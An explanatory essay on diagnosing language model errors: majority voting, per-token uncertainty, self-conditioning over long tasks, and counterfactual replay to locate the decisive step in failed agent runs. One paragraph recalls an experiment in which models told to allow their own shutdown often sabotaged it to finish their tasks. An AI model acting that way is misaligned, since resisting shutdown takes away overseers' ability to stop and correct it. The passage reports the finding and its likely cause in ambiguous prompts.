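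Reporting the two parts of the error separately is safer than reporting their ratio. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this for seven recent models by checking whether their probability judgments agreed with each other. For example, a model might put the chance that a news source is careful at 60 percent, and the chance that its report is true at 90 percent if the source is careful and 40 percent if it isn't. Together these imply a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70 percent chance that the report is true, so answering 60 percent when asked directly would be inconsistent.

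Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the gap between the two answers varies around zero as the wording changes, it is noise. If it stays on one side of zero, the model's judgments really are inconsistent. The average of three gaps still has a third of a single gap's noise variance, so Potash subtracted that amount before estimating the persistent part.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 on a log-odds scale, and similar amounts of noise. But the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Asking again and averaging should therefore help GLM more, although the margins of error overlap.

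### When a majority vote helps

The usual way to exploit scattered errors is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. Researchers call this majority voting or self-consistency. It works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if the model is right less than half the time.

Suppose two models are each right on 40 percent of runs. The first splits its errors evenly among three wrong answers, giving each on 20 percent of runs. The second always makes the same error, so it gives one wrong answer on 60 percent of runs. If ties are broken at random, the vote picks the correct answer with the following probabilities.

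| Runs | Three wrong answers at 20% each | One wrong answer at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 51% | 32% |
| 100 | about 99% | about 2% |

Voting brings the first model close to perfect accuracy but makes the second much less accurate. If a developer used the votes as training labels, the training would also reinforce the second model's mistake.

Real benchmarks contain both kinds of problem. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models 64 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA. Voting raised average accuracy from 34 to 37 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27 to 31 percent for Llama-3-8B. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57 percent of the questions for Qwen and 66 percent for Llama. The average still rose because a few questions gained a lot, up to 70 percentage points.

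Bahuguna tested a rule that trusted a small vote only when the runs agreed. It accepted the most common of eight answers if at least three-quarters of the runs gave it, and otherwise voted with all 64. This saved some runs but did not improve accuracy. Wrong answers can recur as easily as right ones, so strong agreement does not show that an answer is correct. Even among the questions where the runs agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right only about half the time, and Llama's 29 percent of the time.

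These were small models that did not reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of reasoning on two Qwen3 models that can run with it on or off using the same weights. Each model attempted every problem in five benchmarks eight times in each mode. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent.

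That should make voting less useful, but reasoning also made the models right more often. On average, the share of problems that the models solved in fewer than half their runs fell from 37 to 14 percent. The two effects roughly cancelled out on the competition problems, where voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in either mode.

Althoubi's result is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors, because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning rather than longer reasoning with shorter. A model may fail on fewer problems when it reasons and repeat the same error more often on those it fails, while its errors are still least consistent in its longest runs.

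### Signs of failure within a single run

Voting multiplies the compute needed for each answer, so it would help to know from one run whether more runs are worthwhile. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, measured a model's uncertainty at each token as it reasoned, using the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens. Their five measures included the gap between the two most likely tokens. They then trained a simple classifier on these measures to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. The classifier saw either the whole run or only its beginning, which ranged from the first 128 tokens to the first 2,048.

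If the beginning of a run predicted failure better than the whole run, they called the failures "committed". On their account, the model locks onto a wrong path early, and what it writes afterward only adds noise to the signal. The commitment point is the length of the beginning that predicted failure best. If the whole run predicted failure best, they called the failures "persistent", by which they meant that the model stayed uncertain throughout. Of 23 model-benchmark combinations, 14 showed the committed pattern and 9 the persistent one.

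Thoria and colleagues expected committed failures to produce the same wrong answer on every run, so that voting would select it. They expected persistent failures to produce answers that differ between runs, in which case voting could help. Their evidence for this is weak. All 14 committed cases fit the prediction that an early portion would do better than the whole, but the researchers had used that same result to label them committed. The average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels also describe a model's failures on a whole benchmark, so they can't be used to classify a single failure.

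The practical test ran three models on GPQA Diamond, 15 times per question. For Gemma4-31B, whose failures were committed, one could skip voting on the 30 percent of questions where the model seemed most certain, because these included almost none of the questions that the vote got wrong. For the two Qwen models, whose failures were persistent, one could safely skip voting on about 20 percent.

However, agreement among the 15 runs predicted failure far better than the token measures did for all three models. If Gemma's committed failures had mostly repeated the same wrong answer, agreement should have been a poor guide for that model. For now, the token measures can save money by identifying cases where one run is probably enough, but they don't reliably identify cases where a vote would return the same wrong answer.

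### Matching the remedy to the failure

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), turns these ideas into a table of failure patterns, each with a remedy that may fit and one that will probably waste effort. Here are five of its eight rows in plainer words.

| What the failures look like | Remedy that may fit | Remedy likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
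| The same wrong formulation of the problem in every sample | Reformulate the problem or plan again | Majority voting |
| The same arithmetic or factual slip in every sample | Check the step by running code | Longer reasoning |
| Answers vary, but the correct one keeps coming up | Majority voting, or ranking the answers | One longer chain of reasoning |
| An early choice closes off other approaches | Branch and keep several approaches open | Checking a single attempt |
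| The model loses track of facts or of how they depend on each other | Keep a structured record of them | More agents or longer reasoning |

Another row covers an early error that invalidates the steps after it. Rerunning the whole attempt is a poor remedy for such an error, and resampling from the faulty step may work better.

The first two rows matter most for telling method errors from execution slips. Cai and colleagues describe a model that sets up the right equations for a word problem and then makes the same arithmetic slip in several samples. Voting would select the wrong answer, just as it would if the equations were wrong. But the method is sound, and a developer who took the repetition as proof of a method error might teach the model a different way to set up the equations. That would waste effort and could make the model worse at setting them up. Having a program do the arithmetic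 would fix the slip.

Recurrence alone therefore does not prove that an error is a method error, and variation does not prove an execution slip, as VanLehn's pupil with three different repairs showed. The cause can also be a flaw in the question. Graham and colleagues recall an experiment in which models that had been told to allow their own shutdown often sabotaged it to finish their tasks. Other researchers later found that this largely stopped once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority. The behavior probably varied because the models interpreted an ambiguous instruction differently from run to run, and the remedy was a clearer prompt.

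Cai and colleagues give the same warning about their whole table: a failure pattern "does not uniquely identify its cause". They offer the table as a hypothesis, and the published results they collect are only suggestive. Codex, an older model, solved 61 percent of word problems with large numbers when it wrote programs, up from 23 percent when it reasoned in words. This shows that running code helps with large numbers, but not that the failures it fixed were the ones that had recurred across samples.

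To test the table, they call for comparing remedies at equal computation budgets. Without a fixed budget, a remedy could do better simply by using more computation. Effort aimed at the suspected cause should help more than the same effort spent elsewhere. One could first sort a model's failures by pattern, then spend, say, 20,000 tokens per problem on planning again, on checking by code, or on voting. If the table is right, planning again should work best on the repeated wrong formulations and code on the repeated arithmetic slips. If the same remedy worked best everywhere, or if longer reasoning helped equally whatever the failure, sorting failures by pattern would be pointless.

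### The cost of correcting every miss

Changing a sound method after a chance failure is the opposite mistake to rerunning a model whose method is wrong, and we can calculate the harm it does. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with a funnel. Someone drops marbles through the funnel at a target on a table, and each marble rolls a little way in a random direction before it stops. If the funnel stays above the target, the marbles come to rest around it with variance σ².

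Now suppose the person tries to correct each miss. If a marble stops 3 cm to the right of the target, they move the funnel 3 cm to the left. The next marble happens to roll 1 cm to the left, so it stops 4 cm from the target. It would have stopped 1 cm away if they had left the funnel alone.

To get the general result along one direction, let *e*(*t*) be the random roll of marble *t*, with each roll independent of the others. After the first correction, the funnel always sits at −*e*(*t*) when marble *t* + 1 drops, because each move cancels the previous landing point exactly. That marble therefore lands at

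*e*(*t* + 1) − *e*(*t*).

The variance of a difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the landing points now have variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². Careful correction has doubled the variance and increased the typical miss by about 41 percent.

If the funnel is off target by a distance *b*, leaving it alone gives an average squared miss of *b*² + σ². Correcting after every miss removes the offset but still gives 2σ², so it helps only if *b*² is greater than σ². A better policy is to watch *n* marbles, average their misses and move the funnel once. This removes the offset except for an error with variance σ²/*n*, so the average squared miss becomes σ² + σ²/*n*, or 1.1σ² with ten marbles.

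A developer who rewrites a model's instructions after every failure, or an agent that adds a new rule to its notes each time, risks the same mistake as someone who moves the funnel after every marble. Resampling lets them see several results before they change anything. The comparison is loose, because changing instructions does not offset an error by an exact amount, as moving the funnel does, and a bad rule can do more harm than doubling the variance. However, averaging many runs of one problem shows only where that problem's answers center, and a faulty setup or a recurring arithmetic error can each put that center in the wrong place.

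### When to change the method

Whether to change a method depends on how likely it is to be faulty and on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the method is faulty, *G* the gain from fixing it if it is, and *H* the harm from altering it if it is sound. On average, a change is worth

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*H*,

which is positive when

*p* > *H*/(*G* + *H*).

The threshold is 50 percent if the gain and the harm are equal, and 90 percent if altering a sound method does nine times as much harm as fixing a faulty one does good. In the previous section's invented class, a pupil who got one trigger problem wrong had an 80 percent chance of having the malrule, and a second wrong answer raised this to 97 percent. A teacher using the 50 percent threshold should therefore reteach the method after the first wrong answer, while one using the 90 percent threshold should set a second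 problem first.

The rule also gives the value of that second problem. At an 80 percent chance of a malrule, changing the method would do more harm than good on average, so without further evidence the teacher should leave it alone, which gains nothing. If she sets the second problem, there is a 76 percent chance that the pupil has the malrule and gets it wrong, and a 2 percent chance that the pupil's method is sound and he slips again. Reteaching only after a second wrong answer is therefore worth about 0.76*G* − 0.02 × 9*G*, or nearly 0.6*G*. A test is worth running if this gain outweighs the effort it takes, and testing a language model again usually takes little compute.

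The threshold for changing a given model can vary with how the developer would make the change. Retraining alters the weights for every user and every task and is hard to undo selectively, so *H* is large. A note in one agent's instructions is easy to delete, so a developer can reasonably try it on weaker evidence. *G* grows with the number of future problems on which the faulty method would give a wrong answer. A developer who leaves the method alone can use a vote or a calculator in the meantime.

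In this rule, *p* is the probability that the method is faulty, which can be much lower than the probability that the error will recur. Suppose a model gets a word problem wrong, and a developer initially estimates a 50 percent chance of a one-off slip, a 25 percent chance of a recurring arithmetic error and a 25 percent chance of a faulty setup. Ten more runs all give the same wrong answer. That practically rules out a one-off slip, but if the other two explanations predict the repetition equally well, each now has a probability of 50 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, the developer should not change the setup yet, and another thousand runs of the same problem would not change the probability. Testing a version with numbers small enough for the model to handle reliably would change it, because a faulty setup should still give a wrong answer, while a recurring arithmetic error should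 disappear.

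## Measuring execution separately from planning

Shrinking the numbers in a word problem isolates errors in the setup. To isolate errors of execution, researchers can give the model a correct plan and all the facts it needs, so that any remaining error must come from carrying out the plan.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple task of this kind. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its value, adds it to a running total and writes the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the totals after those two words are 88 and 57. Each word determines the next step and the dictionary supplies its value, so the model needs no planning or outside knowledge.

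One study tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, telling them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But the share of runs without a mistake fell quickly over later turns, dropping below half within 15 turns even for Qwen3-32B, the best model. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones that were just as accurate on a single step.

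The models could look up words or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly for a long time when they did only one of these tasks. Keeping a running total of numbers supplied directly was harder, and combining that with the lookup was harder still. A few of the errors were not really slips. Qwen3-8B often wrote "39 + 51 = 90" where the required format allowed only the total, which counted as a failure even though showing the working is a sensible way to add.

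### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*. It falls to one half when

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p* ≈ 0.69 / (1 − *p*).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | about 2 |
| 99% | about 69 | about 22 |
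| 99.9% | about 693 | about 223 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent lets it complete tasks ten times longer. The illusion in the paper's title is that this gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

The formula also matters for diagnosing failures. A model that follows a sound method with 99 percent accuracy per step will fail a 500-step task more than 99 times in 100. Ten runs would probably all fail, so someone who looked only at the outcomes would see consistent failure, even though each run failed because of a different slip.

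Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Models do sometimes recover. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took written reasoning that had led a model to the right answer, corrupted one step and made the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27 percent of the continuations, reached the right answer without correcting it in 45 percent and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28 percent. A simpler, rule-based count put the last figure at 43 percent. The formula can therefore be too pessimistic when a model has a chance to notice a mistake or work around it.

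### How one slip leads to others

In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so each mistake counted only once. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the runs went on. Either the growing text made each step harder, or the model's own earlier mistakes made new ones more likely.

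To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect with an error-free record, but they too did worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to write the most likely continuation of a text, since a record full of errors is likely to continue with another one. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) likewise reports controlled tests in which earlier errors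 and length each reduced the accuracy of what a model wrote later.

Self-conditioning breaks the independence assumption. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 99 percent of steps right until its first mistake and 80 percent after it. Over 69 steps, half of its runs contain no mistakes, as the formula predicts from the 99 percent figure, but the other half contain between eight and nine on average. Across all the runs, the model gets about 94 percent of steps right. Putting that average into the formula would wrongly predict that half the runs go wrong within 11 steps instead of 69. Predicting how long a model will last without a mistake therefore requires measuring its accuracy on steps with no earlier mistakes.

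In this way, a one-off slip can become a recurring error within a single run. Someone who read only that run might see a dozen similar mistakes and conclude that the method was wrong, even though a fresh run would probably contain none of them.

A slip can also persist because the model builds on a wrong value. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records and number each answer. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's answers, around step 100, so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. It still added 1 correctly each time, so scoring each update would show no further errors, while scoring the count itself would show an error at every later step. When Serval repeated the correct count before each message, the model returned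 to it within two steps.

Serval also warns against reading too much into a success rate that falls over time, because a constant error rate produces a falling curve too. Telling whether errors become more frequent requires measuring the error rate per step among runs that have not yet had one. In the ledger task, this rate rose from 0.2 to 1.1 percent for recognizing records that had appeared before. The model did not miss more of the repeats from 5 or 40 steps back, but the later part of the task included harder repeats from 150 and 300 steps back, and the model also began to flag new records as repeats.

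Letting a model think before it answers helps a great deal. With thinking, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. One possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not think. Thinking also let models process more words in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models could not handle more than six words, while GPT-5 with thinking handled 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking handled 432. These models date from 2025, so the counts are probably out of date.

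Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that thinking fixes self-conditioning may hold only for tasks like theirs. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it themselves. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52 to 18 percent. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on those problems but fell from 88 to 82 percent on the 2025 set. In a number puzzle, the models' new solutions resembled the wrong ones in structure, and telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. A worked attempt at the same problem probably influences a model more than a wrong total from an earlier turn.

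Resampling should take the conversation history into account. A model asked to try again in the same conversation may repeat an error that it would not make in a new one, and a model that reliably solves a problem from a clean start may fail it after some wrong turns. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy on individual spatial problems from a clean start correlated only weakly (0.13) with its accuracy after two earlier errors, while for Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73.

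Self-conditioning is harder to measure in agents. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20 percent of failures on one benchmark, 33 percent on a second and 48 percent on a third. They acknowledge that deciding which steps count as correct is subjective.

### Hard steps and recovery

If a model's earlier errors cause new ones, hiding them is an obvious remedy. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried this in *LEAD* on two puzzles, with the winning strategy in the prompt. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. For each move, they made a new call to the model and gave it the current board but none of the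 earlier moves.

Asking for one move at a time usually worked better than having the model write out the whole solution, but a model that cannot see its earlier moves cannot notice that one was wrong. This limitation hardly mattered in Tower of Hanoi. OpenAI's o4-mini got any given step wrong at most 8 percent of the time, and sampling several answers for each move and taking the most common one can remove scattered errors like these. In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini was nearly perfect on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers a side it failed more than half the time on a few steps. It tended to make the same error on those steps, so the vote chose the wrong move.

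LEAD, the method the paper is named after, uses more context when the answers disagree. The model writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current board and also from the previous one. The program discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. With 12 checkers a side, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 16 percent of runs with ordinary voting and 56 percent with LEAD, but LEAD used more than four times as many tokens. GPT-5.2's results show why looking ahead can help. The model got its hardest step right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

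LEAD prevents errors more than it repairs them, because it never takes back a move. It also accepts a wrong move if all the first answers agree on it. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers a side, Pushkin and Abbé had to sample 70 first answers per step to make this rare enough.

Pushkin and Abbé also distinguished choosing the wrong move from writing down the wrong board after a move. In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini's errors were mostly of the second kind, typically dropping one checker from a long row of the same color. These are recurring errors in executing the supplied strategy. They suggest numbering the checkers to prevent such errors, but did not test this. In Tower of Hanoi, most errors were wrong moves, even though the prompt explained how to choose them. Supplying a strategy therefore leaves the model more to decide than the running-total task, which supplies every step.

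### Sorting errors by hand and by model

A model predicting what a program will print also works from a supplied plan, because the program specifies every step. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, gave four reasoning models 427 Python programs with 12 inputs each. Accuracy ranged from 85 to 98 percent, depending on the model and the type of input. The researchers read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and sorted the errors into nine categories.

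Nearly half of the errors on valid inputs were computation errors. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 and counted a list of 100 items as 96. Other errors included skipped statements, misjudged conditions and correct reasoning followed by a miscopied answer. Some errors, however, came from not knowing Python. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that a loop counting down from −11 to 0 would run, when it never starts. That misconception would cause the same error on every such loop, so it is a method error within a single step. Unlike the running-total task, this task supplies the plan but not all of the knowledge needed to carry it out.

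Three of the authors labeled the errors independently, and three others reviewed the labels and settled disagreements by discussion, though another passage in the paper mentions two reviewers. The authors don't report how often the first three agreed, so it is hard to know how closely another team would reproduce the categories. The finding that arithmetic is the largest category is probably reliable, because a wrong sum is easy to recognize. The distinction between other categories, such as skipping a statement and failing to check a fact, is less clear.

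The researchers also tested the computation error label by supplying the correct value. For 439 of these errors, they calculated the value with a line of Python, gave it to the model along with the sound part of its reasoning, and asked it to finish. This fixed 58 percent of the failures. In the rest, there were further faults, or the model ignored the value or made a new mistake. The researchers report no comparison in which the model continued from the same point without the value, so some of the 58 percent may have been slips that the model would not have repeated anyway.

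In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' errors changed as they trained on mathematics problems. Planning and strategy errors fell more than all other errors in every model they tracked. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the other errors did not fall at all.

People drew up the categories for this study, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigned them. It received the problem, a reference solution and the failed attempt, and chose the most significant reason for the failure. The paper reports no check of GPT-4o's labels against human judgment; a later section covers how reliable such labels are. Because each failure gets only one label, an attempt with a bad plan and a wrong sum will probably count as a planning error. If training fixes the plan but not the sum, the failure on that problem moves to the execution category.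 The number of execution errors can therefore stay level even while the trained model makes fewer of them.

Changing the training gives better evidence that planning was holding these models back. Wang and colleagues gave extra credit to phrases that steer a solution, such as "let's try a different approach". One Qwen3 model trained this way scored 73.1 percent on a 2024 competition, compared with 68.5 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method did not consistently improve Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers think could not carry out its plans reliably enough to benefit.

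Researchers can also look for separate abilities without labeling errors. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models to several language models' results on 1,040 planning problems. Two abilities explained the results better than one, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. The first ability, working out which actions are possible and what they lead to, is close to execution. It improved with model size and written reasoning. The second, judging whether a goal can be reached, hardly improved. Better execution may therefore not fix some planning failures.

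### From a share of failures to a single failure

Supplying correct plans for a set of problems gives an estimate of how many of a model's failures come from faulty planning. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems by itself and 75 when given a correct plan. Faulty plans then seem to account for about 35 of its 60 failures, while the other 25 problems go wrong even with a correct plan. The estimate also needs repeated runs without the plan, because the model might have solved some of the 35 on a second try.

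The estimate does not classify individual failures among the 60. If the model failed a problem on its own but solved it with the plan, its own plan may have been wrong, or it may have had a good plan and made a slip that it did not repeat. If it failed both times, its own plan may still have been wrong, with an execution error appearing only once it was given the plan. Finding out what went wrong the first time requires examining the original failed run.

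## Finding the decisive step by replaying failed runs

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. At step 5 it opens an outdated refund policy, and at step 40 it refunds €20 to a customer who was owed €12. The refund is wrong, but it is harder to tell whether the run went wrong at step 5 or step 40. The answer affects the remedy, because if the agent applied the old policy correctly, step 5 is the one to fix.

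Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, define the decisive step by what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Keep the failed run up to step *k*, replace step *k* with another step of about the same size, and let the agent produce everything after it afresh. The decisive step is the earliest one that some replacement can rescue:

*k* = min { *j* : some replacement for step *j* leads to a correct result }.

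In the example, either opening the current policy at step 5 or refunding €12 at step 40 would make the run succeed. Under the definition, step 5 is the decisive step and the error at step 40 is a consequence.

Taken literally, it can also pick step 1. An agent that chooses partly at random may succeed after almost any restart, so one lucky rerun would be enough to blame a harmless first step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring the step itself to be an error, but someone then has to judge what counts as an error.

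Some failed runs contain no step that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. They looked for the first action after which the agent could no longer reach the correct result, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded, often by handing the customer to a human. Such a run can still have a decisive step under Zhu and colleagues' definition, since replacing the hand-off with the next useful action might make the run succeed.

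### Replaying a run

Counterfactual replay means restarting a failed run from a chosen step, with that step changed or resampled, to see whether the outcome changes. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark on it, using agents that do back-office work for a simulated shop. Their program restores the shop to its state just before the chosen step by repeating the recorded actions, and checks that every result matches the record exactly. It then carries out the replacement action, and the same agent continues to the end. It does this five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's original action, which serves as a placebo. The score is

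causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

The placebo matters because agents often recover without help. Canale and Soulis selected runs that failed repeatedly, but when they restarted these runs from a random step and kept the original action, 27.7 percent of the restarts succeeded.

In one run of 44 steps, the agent sent a customer an email that lacked required content. Thirteen models proposed fixes, and these are the results for ten of them.

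| Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Change the refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

Unless a failed run is also replayed with the original step, a lucky success can be mistaken for evidence that the changed step was decisive. *CausalFlow* (2026), for example, reports that many failed runs succeeded after a single step was changed, but according to Canale and Soulis, it did not measure how often the same runs would have succeeded with the original step.

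In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks. Up to three complete reruns fixed 6.9 percent of them. A single intervention at a suspicious-looking step, with an instruction suited to the symptom, fixed 20.2 percent. Intervening at a random step fixed 3.7 percent, and intervening at the last step fixed 1.3 percent. The design does not separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the instruction.

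Luan and colleagues also found that a rerun can succeed without correcting the fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never obtained the weather records, but on a rerun they guessed 30 percent from general historical patterns, and the grader accepted it. Also, of 54 runs that had originally succeeded, 39 failed at least once when rerun three times.

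### Chance and interacting steps

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) treats each replay as a sample from a range of possible outcomes. In the basic operation, the agent chooses again at step *k* from exactly the same history, then continues to the end. Repeating this many times gives a failure rate, which Shah reports with a confidence interval.

Resampling one step also resamples everything after it, which makes it hard to tell which step caused the failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent looks up an order, decides whether to refund it and then issues the refund. It decides wrongly 60 percent of the time, whatever the lookup returns. In a failed run, resampling the decision lowers the failure rate from 100 to 60 percent. Resampling only the last step changes nothing, because the agent has already decided. Resampling the lookup also lowers the rate to 60 percent, because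 the agent then makes a new decision, so the harmless lookup looks as important as the decision.

Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling clearly changes the outcome, which here is the decision. This is close to the opposite of Zhu and colleagues' rule, and the two can select different steps. If the refund agent had a fair chance of noticing the policy's date at step 39, Shah would pick that step because it was the last point at which a new choice could make the run succeed. Knowing this helps a developer decide where to add a check, but a developer who wants to stop agents from opening old policies needs to find step 5. The step selected also depends on the number of samples, since more samples can reveal small effects at later steps.

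Some failures happen only when the agent makes two errors. Suppose a run fails only if the agent misreads an order and also skips a check, and each error independently recurs 30 percent of the time when that step is resampled. The failure rate is 100 percent with both errors kept, 30 percent with one resampled, and 9 percent with both resampled. Each error seems to account for 70 percentage points of the failure rate, for a total of 140, but resampling both lowers the rate by only 91.

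The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, resolves this by averaging over the order in which one adds the errors. Adding the misreading first raises the failure rate from 9 to 30 percent, and adding it second raises it from 30 to 100. Its share is

(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455,

and the skipped check gets the same, so the shares add up to 0.91. In a simulation with this total, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two errors and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Shah has tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes. The number of combinations doubles with each additional step, so for longer runs the program has to sample them.

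Even testing steps one at a time takes a lot of compute when a run has dozens of them. Zhu and colleagues test fewer steps by running the model on the same problem until it succeeds, then testing mainly the places where the failed run departs from the successful one. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, finding a successful run takes 1/*p* attempts on average. They drop any problem the model doesn't solve within the allowed number of attempts. This excludes the problems it always gets wrong, which are the most likely to involve a recurring method error.

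### Finding the step from the transcript

If a model could find the decisive step by reading the record of a run, most of this replaying would be unnecessary. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests this ability on 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems where annotators had marked the decisive step. According to Naagarajan and Streif, models in the original tests correctly identified the decisive step in 25.5 percent of runs on one part of the benchmark and 8.8 percent on the other.

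Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several of them directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

| Model | Exact step, shorter runs (9 steps on average) | Exact step, longer runs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
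| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |

The scores on the longer runs are all multiples of 3.6 points, which implies that the test had only 28 runs. That is too few for the differences between models on those runs to mean much.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether small open models encode more information about the decisive step than their answers show. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify the step. On the shorter runs, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14 percent of the time, while the probe found it 48 percent of the time. They raised the model's own score to 30 percent by strengthening the link between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and those that write the answer. However, the probe was trained on labeled runs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned where annotators tend to place the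 label.

Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time in their data. This was largely because, by convention, the label for an agent that gives up goes on the last step. On the failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores what happened in the run.

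*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids disputes about which step caused a failure by creating the failures. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step, inserts an error there and lets the run continue to failure. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs based on 26 benchmarks. Deng and colleagues tested three recent models on the original Who&When and on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro. When the models read a whole transcript at once, they found the exact step in 15 to 18 percent of the original runs and 68 to 72 percent of the new ones. Many of the misses in the original runs were close, as the models came within three steps 61 to 73 percent of the time.

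Deng and colleagues' own method maps which earlier results each step used, then traces suspicious steps forward and back. It reached 49 to 53 percent on the original runs and 76 to 80 percent on the new ones. The scores may differ between the benchmarks partly because an inserted error stands out in a run that was otherwise going well. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReCast* that mistakes agents make by themselves can look reasonable until much later.

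### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it rescues the run

ReplayRCA scores a model by causal repair, without using labels. The model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The program discards or shortens free text in the replacement, so the model cannot send the agent advice. The model can earn credit for any step at which one replacement action repairs the run. In the refund example, both step 5 and step 40 would count.

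Canale and Soulis gave 13 models 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest on causal repair, with 51 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with 32. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. Every model failed to rescue the same five runs, possibly because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

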